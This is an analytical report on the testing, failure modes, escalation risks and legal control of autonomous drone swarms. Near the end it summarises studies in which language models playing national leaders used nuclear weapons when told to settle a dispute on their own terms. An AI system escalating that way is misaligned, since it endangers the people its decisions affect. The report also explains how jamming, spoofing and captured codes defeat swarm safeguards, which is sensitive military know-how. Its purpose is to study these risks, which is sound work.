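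Rare failures therefore take an impractical amount of testing to rule out. Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions*, adopt a target from civil aviation for a search-and-rescue swarm of fewer than one uncontrolled drone crash per 10 million flight hours. Showing this through flight tests alone would take 30 million hours without such a crash, or 100 drones flying day and night for 34 years. The researchers instead calculate the rate from the reliability of the parts, and find that the design meets the target if a separate safety monitor on each drone catches more than 99.91% of dangerous faults. By the 3/n rule, engineers could check that figure by injecting about 3,300 faults and missing none, which is realistic in a laboratory.

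The rule also requires independent trials, and swarm trials are seldom independent. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) describes outdoor flights of up to eight drones together. Every half second, each drone calculated a box containing every position it could reach in the next four seconds and broadcast it to the others. If two boxes overlapped, the drones stopped and hovered. When the researchers ordered the drones to the same point, the software detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds ahead.

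If those were 140 independent trials, the failure rate would be at most about 2%. But they came from six swarm deployments that used the same software for a similar task. If only the six deployments count as independent, the bound is 39%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, but nobody can calculate exactly where. This is still better evidence than most of what exists. Phillips and colleagues surveyed 330 research papers on controlling or checking swarms and found that only 8% included an outdoor experiment, and only 1% included one with more than three drones.

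Even a low failure rate can be too high if the weapon has enough chances to fail. Scharre imagines officials approving a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking friendly forces. Over a million encounters with friendly forces, it would make about a hundred such attacks. His real example is the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq in 2003. That was 18% of its 11 engagements, but of the millions of occasions on which a Patriot battery could have observed a friendly aircraft, it was a share too small to have been found on a test range.

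### When every vehicle makes the same mistake

Suppose each vehicle in an attacking swarm of 100 has a 1% chance of hitting something it should not. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one vehicle errs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If every vehicle runs the same software and the same condition causes all of them to err, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance of 100 errors.

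| Wrong attacks in one mission | Errors independent | All err together |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 63% | 1% |
| At least 5 | 0.3% | 1% |
| At least 10 | under 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| All 100 | practically never | 1% |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Suppose one swarm makes one wrong attack in every mission, while another makes a hundred in one mission out of every 100 and none in the rest. Both average one wrong attack per mission, but the second swarm can do far more harm at once. A single wrong attack is grave but familiar in war, and it gives the commander a warning to act on. A hundred at once could destroy a friendly battalion or a refugee column before anyone notices a pattern. They are also much harder to catch in tests, because 99 missions out of 100 show no errors.

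Real swarms fall between the two columns. If a tenth of the errors come from a shared fault, the chance of a mass failure is 0.1% per mission, and the chance of at least one in 200 missions is 18%.

Shared faults do happen. Scharre recalls the first deployment of American F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when eight of them lost all their computer systems on crossing the International Date Line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not shown how the software would react to it. He contrasts this with people, who tend to make different mistakes in the same situation. Soldiers who all have the same bad map can also go wrong together, but there is a fair chance that one of them will look up and notice the error.

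Scharre bases his argument about operational risk on "damage potential", the harm a weapon can do before a person can correct it. He compares four ways to attack enemy radars, all with the same sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has picked. The Harpy, the drone that appeared in the destroyer simulation, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours and then dives into one radar. The other two are hypothetical drones that carry several missiles and return to base, differing only in whether a person approves each shot.

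The weapons are equally likely to mistake a given civilian radar for a military one, but the damage they could then do differs greatly. The HARM can hit the wrong radar only if it is near the missile's aim point, while the Harpy can destroy one anywhere in its area. The drone that needs approval can waste a missile before its operator notices the mistake and stops, whereas the one that doesn't can keep attacking until it has no missiles left. A swarm of 50 drones that don't need approval, each with four missiles, could make 200 wrong attacks.

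He also cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and where one failure quickly leads to another. UNIDIR's *Publications on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Military Artificial Intelligence* (2021) summarises a study that reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous systems facing unfamiliar data. It calls their failures "both inevitable and impossible to anticipate."

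Accidents may be inevitable, but organisations can greatly change how often they happen. By Scharre's account, the US Navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE and has never lost a submarine certified under it. Scharre doubts that many armed forces could apply such discipline to all their autonomous weapons. The 90-day deadline for fielding winning Swarm Forge entries supports his doubt.

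The Patriot case also complicates his preference for a person who approves each attack. In the first of the two shootings, the system mistook a British Tornado for a missile, the device that should have identified the aircraft as friendly failed, and the operator approved the shot. In the second, the operator switched the system to "ready" because of a false missile track, apparently without realising that in its current mode it would then fire by itself. A person cannot be relied on to stop the first error but can pause before the second, which is why Scharre compares the operator to a circuit breaker. If a swarm attacks 40 vehicles in two minutes, the operator may not have time to pause.

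### Mathematical checks and simulation

Model checking can in principle show more than testing. A program checks every state that a mathematical model of the system can reach for violations of a rule, such as two drones occupying the same spot. If it finds none, the rule holds throughout the model, without the 3/n uncertainty that remains after n tests with no failures.

Model checking becomes harder as a swarm grows because the number of possible arrangements rises quickly. *Symmetry Reduction Enables Model Checking of More Complex Emergent Behaviours* (2015) reports that earlier researchers could not get beyond three robots on an eight-by-eight grid. Three robots can occupy such a grid in 262,144 ways and five in more than a billion, ignoring the directions they face. The 2015 paper went further by recording the robots' positions relative to one another, so that equivalent arrangements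 count once. It also got different results for the cases the earlier researchers had already checked. Two models of the same swarm can disagree even if neither contains arithmetical mistakes, because a proof about one model holds only for that model.

Another shortcut is to count how many vehicles are in each state instead of tracking each one. If 50 identical drones can each be in one of six states, there are about 8 × 10³⁸ combinations but only about 3.5 million possible sets of counts, which a computer can easily check. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) notes that such methods work only if all the robots behave alike. This is a problem for Swarm Forge, which aims to use mixed swarms.

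Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, tested one small swarm with several methods to see whether the results agreed. Five robots fetched items in a mock cloakroom 3.7 metres square and were supposed to stay out of a zone in front of the fire exit. The team ran 1,000 simple simulations, ten detailed ones and five trials with real robots, each lasting 200 seconds. They also used the simulation data to build models for a model checker.

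Every method showed robots entering the zone, which is unsurprising because they wandered at random and nothing told them where the exit was. A robot was in the zone for an average of 46 seconds in the detailed simulation and 73 seconds in reality. Two or more robots crowded the strip around it for 11 seconds in simulation and 44 in reality. Five trials are too few to tell how much of the gap is chance, but a planner who relied on the simulation would have been too optimistic on every measure. The model checker could not correct this, because its numbers came from the simulations. It did show that robots in the simple simulation were more often avoiding each other than working, a fault that no test of a single robot could reveal.

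The same gap appears in single drones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a program that feeds a simulated drone unusual sequences of commands to provoke faults. The researchers tested six of these faults in real flights, and four occurred. The other two involved the geofence, a boundary the drone must not cross, and the failsafe, its response when something goes wrong. Simulation was therefore least reliable for the functions meant to contain a drone when its other software fails.

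Because nobody can check everything beforehand, some engineers check the swarm while it flies, as Phillips and colleagues did with their box method. This can work with any coordination software, however strange, as long as the monitor detects a collision in advance. The weak point is the radio, since about 40% of the messages never arrived. The researchers reasoned that if a drone sends five in a row, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. But this assumes that the losses are independent. A jammer that blocks the first message will probably block the other four, so the safety monitor is exposed to correlated failures, as the swarm's software is.

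*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (2026) describes a monitor for reconnaissance swarms, tried so far in simulation, that tracks which messages failed to arrive and reports "unknown" when it can't determine whether the swarm is keeping to its rules. Missing messages are no longer taken as a sign that all is well, but the commander still has to decide what to do when the result is unknown.

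### Limits in place of predictions

A commander can limit what a swarm is able to do even if nobody can predict what it will do. Scharre accepts a version of this argument. He thinks armed forces could already lawfully use some autonomous weapons against military vehicles, or in places without civilians, such as under the sea, if they put tight enough limits on where and for how long the weapons operated.

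Suppose a commander sends 50 drones into a box of 4 by 5 kilometres for 15 minutes, allows them to attack only armoured vehicles, and caps the number of attacks at ten. The drones may take any path. If the limits hold, the worst outcome is ten wrong attacks inside those 20 square kilometres. If a hundred armed drones all erred together, the same cap would prevent at least nine-tenths of the harm they could do. The commander then needs to know what is in the box, which scouts and maps can help to establish, rather than what the swarm will do. If the box contains a village with a bus route, the commander can choose a different box.

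The limits are also much easier to test than the swarm. An engineer can run a timer 30,000 times in a laboratory. But limits don't make the attacks accurate. A swarm limited to ten attacks can still do unacceptable harm if it hits the wrong targets, and it fails at its task if it uses all ten on wrecks.

The four limits are not equally reliable. The time limit holds even if the software fails, because the batteries run out. The cap on attacks holds because only ten of the 50 drones are armed. The area limit depends on each drone determining its position correctly. The restriction to armoured vehicles is the least reliable, because it depends on recognition software that all the drones share and that an enemy can fool. Scharre cites a study in which image-recognition networks identified animals or objects, with more than 99.6% confidence, in images that looked to people like static or wavy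 lines.

### Lost links, false signals and capture

A cap on attacks that exists only in software can fail when the links between drones fail. Suppose the drones keep a shared count and stop after ten attacks. If jamming splits them into two groups that cannot communicate with each other, each group can make up to ten attacks, so the swarm can make up to 20 without any drone breaking its rule. Giving ten drones one permission each before launch prevents this, but a permission is lost whenever the enemy shoots down the drone that holds it.

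The commander's stop order also travels by radio, and Scharre describes three options for a vehicle that can no longer receive it. A fail-safe vehicle attacks only targets that a person has already authorised and does not defend itself with lethal force. A fail-dangerous vehicle follows the same rule for attacks but may use limited force in self-defence. A fail-deadly vehicle may attack new targets on its own. In a swarm, the fail-dangerous option may allow more force than it first appears to, because someone has to decide whether "self-defence" covers one drone firing to protect another.

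American policy initially leaned towards caution. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that under the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, a weapon that cannot carry out an engagement as its operator intended should ask for further input or break off. If it has lost its link to the operator, its only remaining option is to break off.

The design by Giacomossi and colleagues is similarly cautious. A drone that loses contact with the swarm flies home, and one whose satellite navigation becomes unreliable lands. These rules are sensible for a rescue mission. Over enemy territory, the first lets an enemy send the whole attack home by jamming its links, and the second delivers working drones into the enemy's hands. The safer the response to a lost link, the more an enemy gains by cutting it, so commanders who keep losing swarms this way will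 be tempted to let them carry on without one. The time limit partly compensates for this, since a swarm that carries on does so for at most 15 minutes.

Spoofing can give a drone false satellite positions, so that it leaves the box while its own records show it inside. Its range is then limited only by its battery. At 15 metres per second and with 20 minutes of power, it can reach any point within 18 kilometres of its launch site, an area of about 1,000 square kilometres, or 50 times the size of the box. A commander who expects spoofing should also ask what is in that larger area. The drone could compare its satellite position with its motion sensors or with a camera's view of the ground, and stop attacking if they don't match. This would make spoofing less dangerous to bystanders, but it would also make it easier for the enemy to stop the attack by spoofing.

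Capture is harder to guard against, because a captured drone may contain the software, the limits and the codes the drones use to recognise each other's messages. Giacomossi and colleagues rate unauthorised control of a swarm as catastrophic, on a par with a collision of several drones, and require the drones to authenticate the status reports they exchange. Authentication blocks messages from outsiders, but not from an enemy who has extracted a valid code.

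If each drone enforces its own limits, false messages from a captured drone can misdirect the others within the permitted area but cannot send them out of it. But commanders want to be able to change the limits in flight, and an enemy with the right code could then change them too. Fixing the limits at launch prevents this, but it also means a commander who learns five minutes later that a school bus has entered the area cannot change them. One compromise would be for the drones to accept messages that shrink the area or end the mission and ignore any that enlarge it. An enemy with a stolen code could then call off the attack but could not choose a new target for it.

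## War games and other evidence on escalation

Tight limits on a swarm can contain the damage it does by mistake, but they cannot control how the other side reacts. Escalation means that a crisis becomes more violent or spreads to new places. Sometimes a government chooses to escalate, but escalation can also be accidental, as when a drone malfunctions and fires, or inadvertent, as when a government acts on purpose but misjudges how its opponent will take it. No swarm has yet set off a wider war, so the evidence comes from arguments, war games, and incidents involving single drones or drones that were not linked together.

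### From a swarm to a wider war

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017) makes one of the fullest cases that swarms are dangerous in a crisis. It describes how both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack during the Cold War. The causes included sunlight reflecting off clouds and training tapes accidentally fed into a warning system. People checked, found that the alarms were false and held back. They had time to check because a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and a bomber took hours.

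A swarm would leave much less time. If it turns to attack from two kilometres away at 50 metres per second, about the speed of a Shahed, it arrives in 40 seconds. An officer on the spot might have time to launch a defence, but no president could find out whether the attack was deliberate.

Armed forces that expect such attacks have a reason to let software respond, and if both sides do this, two automated forces may react to each other. Altmann and Sauer imagine two swarms close together when each side half expects war. The software on one side mistakes the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, or a sudden manoeuvre for an attack, and fires at once because drones that wait may not survive. Neither army can rehearse this encounter without the other's software. Coordination adds to the danger, because a swarm that regroups after losing a vehicle may turn abruptly, while a salvo on pre-programmed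 routes is less likely to surprise an opponent this way.

Whether the exchange grows or dies out depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose a false alarm makes one side send 10 drones. The other side sends 1.2 drones for each one it sees coming, and the first side answers each of those with 1.5. Every full exchange multiplies the attack by 1.2 × 1.5, or 1.8, so after ten exchanges about 3,570 drones are on their way. At 15 seconds per exchange, that takes two and a half minutes. If the second side sent only 0.6 drones for each one, the multiplier would be 0.9 and the attack would shrink to three or four drones after ten exchanges. One side can therefore stop the escalation if it responds weakly enough to bring the multiplier below 1, but neither side knows how strongly the other will respond.

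*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) presents an extreme version of this mechanism in a fictional scenario. Governments write "red lines" into the software of huge drone fleets, and the fleets trigger each other until almost everyone is dead. The scenario is an illustration, not a forecast. In it, leaders who want to loosen the rules look weak at home, an obstacle that the arithmetic leaves out.

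Even leaders with time to think may not know whether a drone crossed a border because someone ordered it to, because its software chose the route, or because false satellite signals sent it off course. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* (2024) explains why the existing rules for ships and aircraft help little. Some require precautions that an unmanned vessel cannot take, such as keeping lookouts on duty, and others cover only vehicles with crews.

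The victim of a drone attack may not know who sent the drone. The political scientist James Johnson (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, points out that drones that can stay in the air for a long time before striking make an attack harder to trace. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank that ran a war game on undersea drones near Taiwan in 2026, lists "less attributable" among the benefits of undersea drones, alongside low cost. But when the sender is hard to identify, the victim is more likely to blame the wrong country.

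Unmanned forces may make governments more willing to use force in the first place, because a failed operation does not leave their own troops dead or captured. CNA, an American defence research organisation, reviewed real operations in *Impact of Unmanned Systems to Escalation Dynamics* and concluded that unmanned vehicles can make leaders more willing to escalate deliberately. A single remotely piloted drone is enough to have this effect, so it does not depend on coordination or autonomy.

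Weapons also make a crisis less stable if they give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Altmann and Sauer expect swarms to do so because they risk no soldiers, cost little and are hard to stop, though they accept that a low price alone does not make armies more likely to use a weapon. Under Lanchester's square law, if one of two equal forces of 100 drones destroys 30 of the other's on the ground, it wins the fight that follows with about 71 left. Striking parked aircraft first gives a similar advantage, though, and small drones are easier to scatter and hide, which reduces what a first strike can achieve.

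Johnson is most worried about nuclear forces. He describes swarms that search for mobile missile launchers, help missiles get through defences, disable radars ahead of a larger attack, or hunt submarines. A state that expected to lose its nuclear weapons this way might use them first. Submarines matter most, because nuclear states count on them surviving an attack, but Johnson reports strong doubts that drones could find them. Drones' sensors probably can't detect a deeply submerged submarine, their batteries limit their range, and the ocean is vast. More optimistic analysts suggest posting drones at the narrow passages that submarines use after leaving port. Johnson thinks that even there, drones with enough range are too slow to follow a submarine.

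Johnson, like Altmann and Sauer, falls back on perception, arguing that a government may panic over a threat that does not exist. This is plausible but hard to test, because the argument does not depend on what the drones can do. Ukraine's Spiderweb raid offers a partial test. Cheap drones reached bombers that belong to Russia's nuclear forces, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons, though it still had its submarines and land-based missiles.

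Altmann and Sauer disagree with Johnson about which conflicts are dangerous. Altmann and Sauer worry about conflicts in which both sides have swarms, and think the mechanisms they describe would not operate against an enemy without them. Johnson expects a weaker nuclear state to feel the most pressure. Both views can be right, because when only one side has swarms there is no loop between two sets of software, but the fear of losing everything at once remains.

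### The flash crash

Altmann and Sauer's best-known example of machines provoking one another is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 9% within minutes and recovered in less than an hour. American regulators traced the start to one fund's program, which was selling about $4 billion of stock-index futures at a pace tied to the volume of trading, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the futures and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. A safeguard at the futures exchange then halted trading for five seconds, after which buyers returned and the price of the futures began to recover.

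In another of their examples, the pricing programs of two Amazon vendors drove the price of an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million. Simple rules can cause such a rise. If one program always charges 25% more than its rival and the other always charges 1% less, each round raises both prices by about 24%, and a $50 book passes $23.7 million after 62 rounds. Neither program is faulty, and the same is true of the two drone forces with a multiplier of 1.8.

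War mostly lacks the safeguards that stopped the crash. The exchange could halt all the traders together, but no authority stands above two armies. A commander who pauses alone may lose the swarm, so each army bears the full risk of its own safeguard and shares the benefit with its enemy. Exchanges could also cancel some of the most absurd trades afterwards, but nobody can cancel a strike. Altmann and Sauer add that small crashes and interventions happen daily, so the exchanges have had a lot of practice. Two armies would face the problem for the first time in a real crisis.

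The battlefield is safer than the stock market in one respect, because drones have to fly to their targets and supplies of batteries, munitions and replacements run out. The exchange that reached 3,570 drones would end when one side had launched everything within range. These limits reduce the damage, but they do not help leaders stop the fighting sooner.

### Games with automated weapons

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes a war game in which players commanded AI and autonomous systems. The speed of those systems led to unintended escalation. This often-quoted result supports Altmann and Sauer. But it comes from a single game in an exploratory study, so it shows that such escalation can happen in a war game but not how often.

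Players also changed the autonomy settings of their weapons to show resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw the steering wheel out of the window. But a signal works only if the opponent can see it. Altmann and Sauer explain that a remotely controlled weapon and an autonomous one can look identical from outside, because the difference may be a box ticked on a screen. An opponent who misses the signal will not back down in response, and the weapon will remain on its new setting.

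Wong and colleagues also concluded that crewed forces may deter better than unmanned ones, but that replacing crews with machines may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. Crewed ships may deter better because attackers know that a government will find it hard to ignore the killing of its sailors, a risk they don't face when attacking an unmanned ship.

In later games, players have tried to keep people in charge and found that this did not protect them. *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, a journalist's account from 2026, describes a game that the Hoover Institution at Stanford ran in the autumn of 2025. The players, who included congressional staff and China specialists, played China's top military commission during a standoff over Taiwan. The fleet commander asked to switch on an AI system that could coordinate the defences of every ship and had been right 95% of the time in tests.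 Every group of players kept the system in a setting that required human approval to fire, however dangerous the crisis became. In the game, the system still fired on an American ship and killed several of its crew.

That misfire was part of the script, so the game provides no evidence that systems with human approval often misfire. But if a system with 95% accuracy had to classify 40 ships and aircraft, and its errors were independent, the chance of at least one mistake would be 87%. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) reports on a similar game, in which 107 national security experts decided whether an automated weapon could fire by itself or only help with targeting. In the scenario, the weapon then misfired and killed Chinese personnel. Games like these are good for studying how people handle the aftermath of an accident.

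The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, expects the same caution from real leaders. It argues that in a blockade of Taiwan, American policymakers would probably confine autonomous weapons to tasks such as gathering intelligence and laying smart mines, because of the risk of escalation. But a war-game player in Washington loses nothing by being cautious. Altmann and Sauer, like Johnson, quote Robert Work, a former American deputy defence secretary, who said that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines but might have to reconsider if a competitor did.

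A game by CNAS and the Hoover Institution came closest to swarm-against-swarm conditions. Breaking Defense reports that it was set in 2030, with an American carrier group supporting the Philippines against China, and both sides fielding large numbers of unmanned aircraft, boats and submarines. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander, organised the game and wrote the report on it (CNAS, 2024). He prepared several possible sets of safety rules for the players to consider. The experts concluded that the United States should follow such rules even if China refused, which Shugart compares to driving carefully among reckless drivers. In terms of the multiplier, a careful side can lower the product without the other's consent. The experts' conclusion is a judgement, because the game did not measure how often crises escalated with and without the rules.

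### Games played by language models

Researchers have also had AI models play the leaders of states, and the results are widely quoted as evidence that AI is inclined to escalate. The strategist Kenneth Payne found that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. League and Dawson of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expected the same in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), but their models, playing two nuclear-armed states in a border dispute, avoided war, although they staged nuclear demonstrations. The models avoided war again when the researchers gave one side extra tactical nuclear weapons. When the researchers then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models used nuclear weapons.

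League and Dawson suspect that the goal mattered more than the model's disposition, but they ran each version only a few times. They also let the models write their own moves, while Payne had them choose from a menu, so they cannot tell which difference mattered. They propose separating the two with a few hundred runs of one model in one scenario, changing the goals and the format of the moves independently. Those runs would not show whether other models behave the same way, because every copy of a model shares its biases. It is also uncertain whether the models were reasoning about the crisis in front of them. In a set of Napoleonic games that League and Dawson ran, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever else had happened.

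None of these models controlled a drone, and no language model is likely to make the split-second choices in a fight between swarms. The studies are relevant to the level above that, where the Pentagon wants software that turns a commander's plain-language orders into tasks for a mixed fleet. Such orders state goals. If a goal alone can turn a restrained model into an aggressive one, an order to keep a strait open may need to include limits on how the swarm does so, even those a commander's staff would take for granted.

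### When the loss is only a machine

The case for unmanned forces as a buffer against escalation rests mainly on one study. For *Wargame of Drones* (2022), Erik Lin-Greenberg recruited 28 people with military experience, half of whom had worked with drones or air defence, and randomly divided them into seven teams. Each team had 30 minutes to plan an American response after a fictional country, Katunia, shot down an American reconnaissance aircraft over an ally's territory. Four teams learned that the aircraft was an unarmed Predator drone. The other three received an otherwise identical scenario in which it was a crewed MC-12 and all four people aboard had died.

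All three teams that had lost a crew recommended a military strike, and none of the four drone teams did. Two of the three planned attacks on Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any troops who got in the way of recovering the bodies. The drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts and a show of force. Teams expressed concern about preventing the next attack more often than anger, including the drone teams, who worried that doing nothing would invite something worse.

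If the type of aircraft had made no difference and three of the seven teams were simply more aggressive, there would be a 1 in 35 chance that all three had been given the crewed version. The direction of the effect is therefore fairly credible, but its size is uncertain. None of the four drone teams struck, but the true share that would strike could be as high as 53%, by the calculation used earlier for clean test records. Lin-Greenberg also surveyed 158 American officers, who chose milder responses when the aircraft was a drone, even if the pilot of the crewed aircraft had been rescued.

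Real incidents mostly point the same way.

| Incident | What was lost | What its owner did next |
|---|---|---|
| North Korea, 1969 | American reconnaissance aircraft, 31 dead | Mobilised large forces |
| Turkey, October 2015 | Russian drone | Ignored the loss in public |
| Turkey, November 2015 | Russian fighter-bomber | Bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria |
| Iran, June 2019 | American Global Hawk drone, worth $130 million | Launched a cyberattack |
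| Black Sea, 2023 | American MQ-9 drone, which Russian pilots forced down | Protested |

The two Turkish cases are the most useful because they involved the same countries and were only a month apart. The Iranian case is more ambiguous than it looks. The World's *Ladder theory part i* (2022) credits the absence of a crew with preventing a wider war, and President Trump said that a person aboard would have made "a big, big difference". But Trump also wrote the next day that he had called off airstrikes ten minutes before they were due, after hearing that about 150 people would die. The United States therefore came close to striking even though no crew was aboard, and Trump's decision about Iranian lives prevented it.

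States also seem more willing to shoot at drones than at crewed aircraft. Dizikes (2025) notes in *How drones are altering contemporary warfare* that NATO countries typically try to shoot down Russian drones that enter their territory, but they intercepted three Russian fighters over Estonia in September 2025 without trying to bring them down. Lin-Greenberg found the same tendency in another war game, where players who expected no retaliation were more willing to attack a rival's drones. None of these incidents involved a swarm.

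### Danger or buffer

Lin-Greenberg concludes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", and War on the Rocks' *Bringing the Swarm to Life* (2024) extends the idea to swarms, which could give leaders more time in a crisis between nuclear powers. A government can send a swarm where it would hesitate to send pilots, and its opponent can shoot the swarm down without killing anyone. Losing a swarm also does not require a rescue like the one for the F-15E crew, and such rescues can widen the fighting.

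The drawback is that confrontations become more frequent, which Lin-Greenberg calls a moral hazard. Drones make rivals safer only if the number of incidents grows by a smaller factor than the danger of each one falls. If two rivals have ten incidents a year with crewed aircraft, each with a 2% chance of starting a war, the chance of a war that year is about 18%. If drones cut the danger of each incident to a quarter, but leaders then allow ten times as many, the chance rises to 39%. Nobody has good estimates of how much drones change the number of incidents or the danger of each one. Drone incidents have so far stayed small, but that is reassuring only about the kinds of incident that have happened.

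The buffer also works only when the losses are machines. Once a swarm kills people, as the automated weapons did in the Hoover game, its owner has no advantage over a government whose pilots did the killing, and may find it harder to explain what happened. Lin-Greenberg also expects repeated attacks on drones to bring stronger responses if they wear down a state's ability to fight, and an opponent who destroys a whole swarm may do that within hours.

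More important, somebody has to choose restraint. The drone teams talked for half an hour before deciding that a Predator was not worth a war, and Trump changed his mind with ten minutes to spare. A swarm that defends itself automatically would respond without anyone considering whether it had lost only machines. The evidence for the buffer comes from unmanned vehicles whose owners decided every response, while the argument for danger is strongest where software decides. An army could keep much of the buffer by letting its swarms evade or withdraw on their own but requiring a person to order any counter-attack, though it would lose more drones.

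### What war games cannot establish

A war game can show that a sequence of events is possible and reveal the reasons players give for their choices, but not how likely the sequence is. Players know that nobody will die, the timetable compresses days into hours, and League and Dawson argue that games push players towards action more strongly than reality does. Few games include enough repetitions, or a control group like Lin-Greenberg's, to separate the effect of a weapon from the players' habits. Lin-Greenberg's players were American, and officers from a country with few drones might care much more about losing one.

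Nuclear escalation is even harder to study with war games, because there is no record to check the games against. Games with human players are least suited to the danger that Altmann and Sauer consider most specific to swarms. Lin-Greenberg's teams had 30 minutes, but a nearby swarm could arrive in 40 seconds. The players' reasoning is also irrelevant if software makes the decisions.

Two swarm programs could instead fight each other thousands of times in a simulator to measure how strongly each responds to the other. This would require both sides' actual software, which armies guard closely because an enemy who knew exactly how a swarm responds could provoke it. So each army can only test its swarm against its own guess about the other's.

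## Law, policy and treaty texts on human control

No army can rehearse against an enemy's swarm software, so much depends on the rules each side sets for its own software. No treaty deals specifically with swarms or autonomous weapons, but the general laws of war, also called international humanitarian law, apply to both. Because software cannot be put on trial, these laws place duties on people and states.

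News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) outlines what those laws require of an attacker. The details are in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, though it accepts the basic duties as binding custom. Distinction means aiming only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to harm civilians excessively compared with the concrete military advantage. Precautions are practical steps that make the other two duties possible, such as checking what the target is, choosing a weapon that endangers fewer civilians, and calling off the attack if the facts change.

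### A convoy on the road

Suppose a commander sends 20 armed drones at 10:00 to destroy 12 trucks carrying an enemy battalion's ammunition. Scouts have seen no civilians nearby. The order covers any truck on a five-kilometre stretch of road until 10:30. At 10:10 eight civilian trucks, full of families leaving a town, turn onto the road behind the army trucks. At 10:12 the swarm finds 20 vehicles, and its software assigns one drone to each.

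The main fault is that the order covers any truck. If 20 unlinked drones each picked a vehicle at random, they would hit about five of the eight lorries on average. Coordination raises that to all eight, because the swarm does not send spare drones to trucks that others are already attacking. If a planner had assigned each drone to one of the 12 army trucks before launch, the spare drones would have gone to those same trucks instead of the lorries.

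| Time | Who can act | What that person can still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Before 10:00 | Planners and the commander | What counts as a target, how large the area is, how long the order lasts, and whether to wait for better information |
| 10:10 | Anyone watching the road | Whether to warn the swarm commander |
| 10:12 | The swarm commander | Whether to stop the attack or exclude the lorries |
| 10:13, when strikes begin | The swarm commander, if the link works | Whether to stop the remaining drones |

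The lorries are civilian, so nobody may attack them, but the law judges people on what they knew or could reasonably have found out. If the commander had good reason to believe the road would stay empty for half an hour, the launch may have been lawful even though the lorries burned. If families had fled along that road every morning that week, it was unlawful. The longer the order lasts, the more the commander has to know about who might arrive.

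Once the lorries appear, the duty to take precautions falls on the swarm commander. The Protocol requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. With twenty vehicles to check in one minute, the commander has three seconds for each, which is probably too little for a proper look. If jamming has cut the link, the commander cannot cancel anything, and no one can intervene after the decision at 10:00.

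The Protocol requires only feasible precautions, but the duty to take them also covers the choice of weapon. An army might argue that it broke no rule at 10:12 because nobody could have reached the drones, but its decision to use a weapon it could not recall would still be subject to that duty.

Proportionality is harder to apply. Suppose a lorry pulls alongside an ammunition truck, so that a strike would kill people in the lorry. If the swarm has already destroyed nine trucks, destroying the tenth may gain the attacker much less than destroying the first did. Software can count lorries, but somebody has to decide the military value of the tenth truck, which changes during the attack.

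What counts as one attack also matters. One judgement before launch might cover the whole mission if it is a single attack, but if every strike is a separate attack, the law requires 20 judgements, and the swarm's software made most of the relevant choices. Several countries, including Britain, have declared that they weigh the military advantage of an attack as a whole. This makes a single judgement easier to defend, but the judgement at 10:00 was based on 12 trucks and no civilians at risk, and by 10:12 both the targets and the people at risk were different.

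Criminal responsibility may fall on nobody. The International Criminal Court can convict someone who deliberately attacks civilians, or who launches an attack knowing that the harm to them will be clearly excessive, but in this case nobody intended to attack civilians or knew that the harm would be excessive. The attacker's state could still owe compensation. According to ThePrint, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the expert talks on autonomous weapons, said in March 2026 that some participants want new rules to close such gaps.

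A narrower order would have prevented much of the harm. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants to limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but returns to ordinary use before the strike, a change of status that does not happen with a tank. Under such a limit the drones would not have attacked the lorries, but they probably would not have attacked the ammunition trucks either, because a truck is often military only by use. Attackers would have to give up many legitimate targets or have a person select them.

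### What makes control meaningful

The British campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate in 2013, and no treaty defines it. Under most definitions, a person who presses a button without understanding what will follow is not in control. The *Statement on Box V* (2026) from Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, calls the user's "functional understanding" of a system a key component. Definitions differ on what else control requires.

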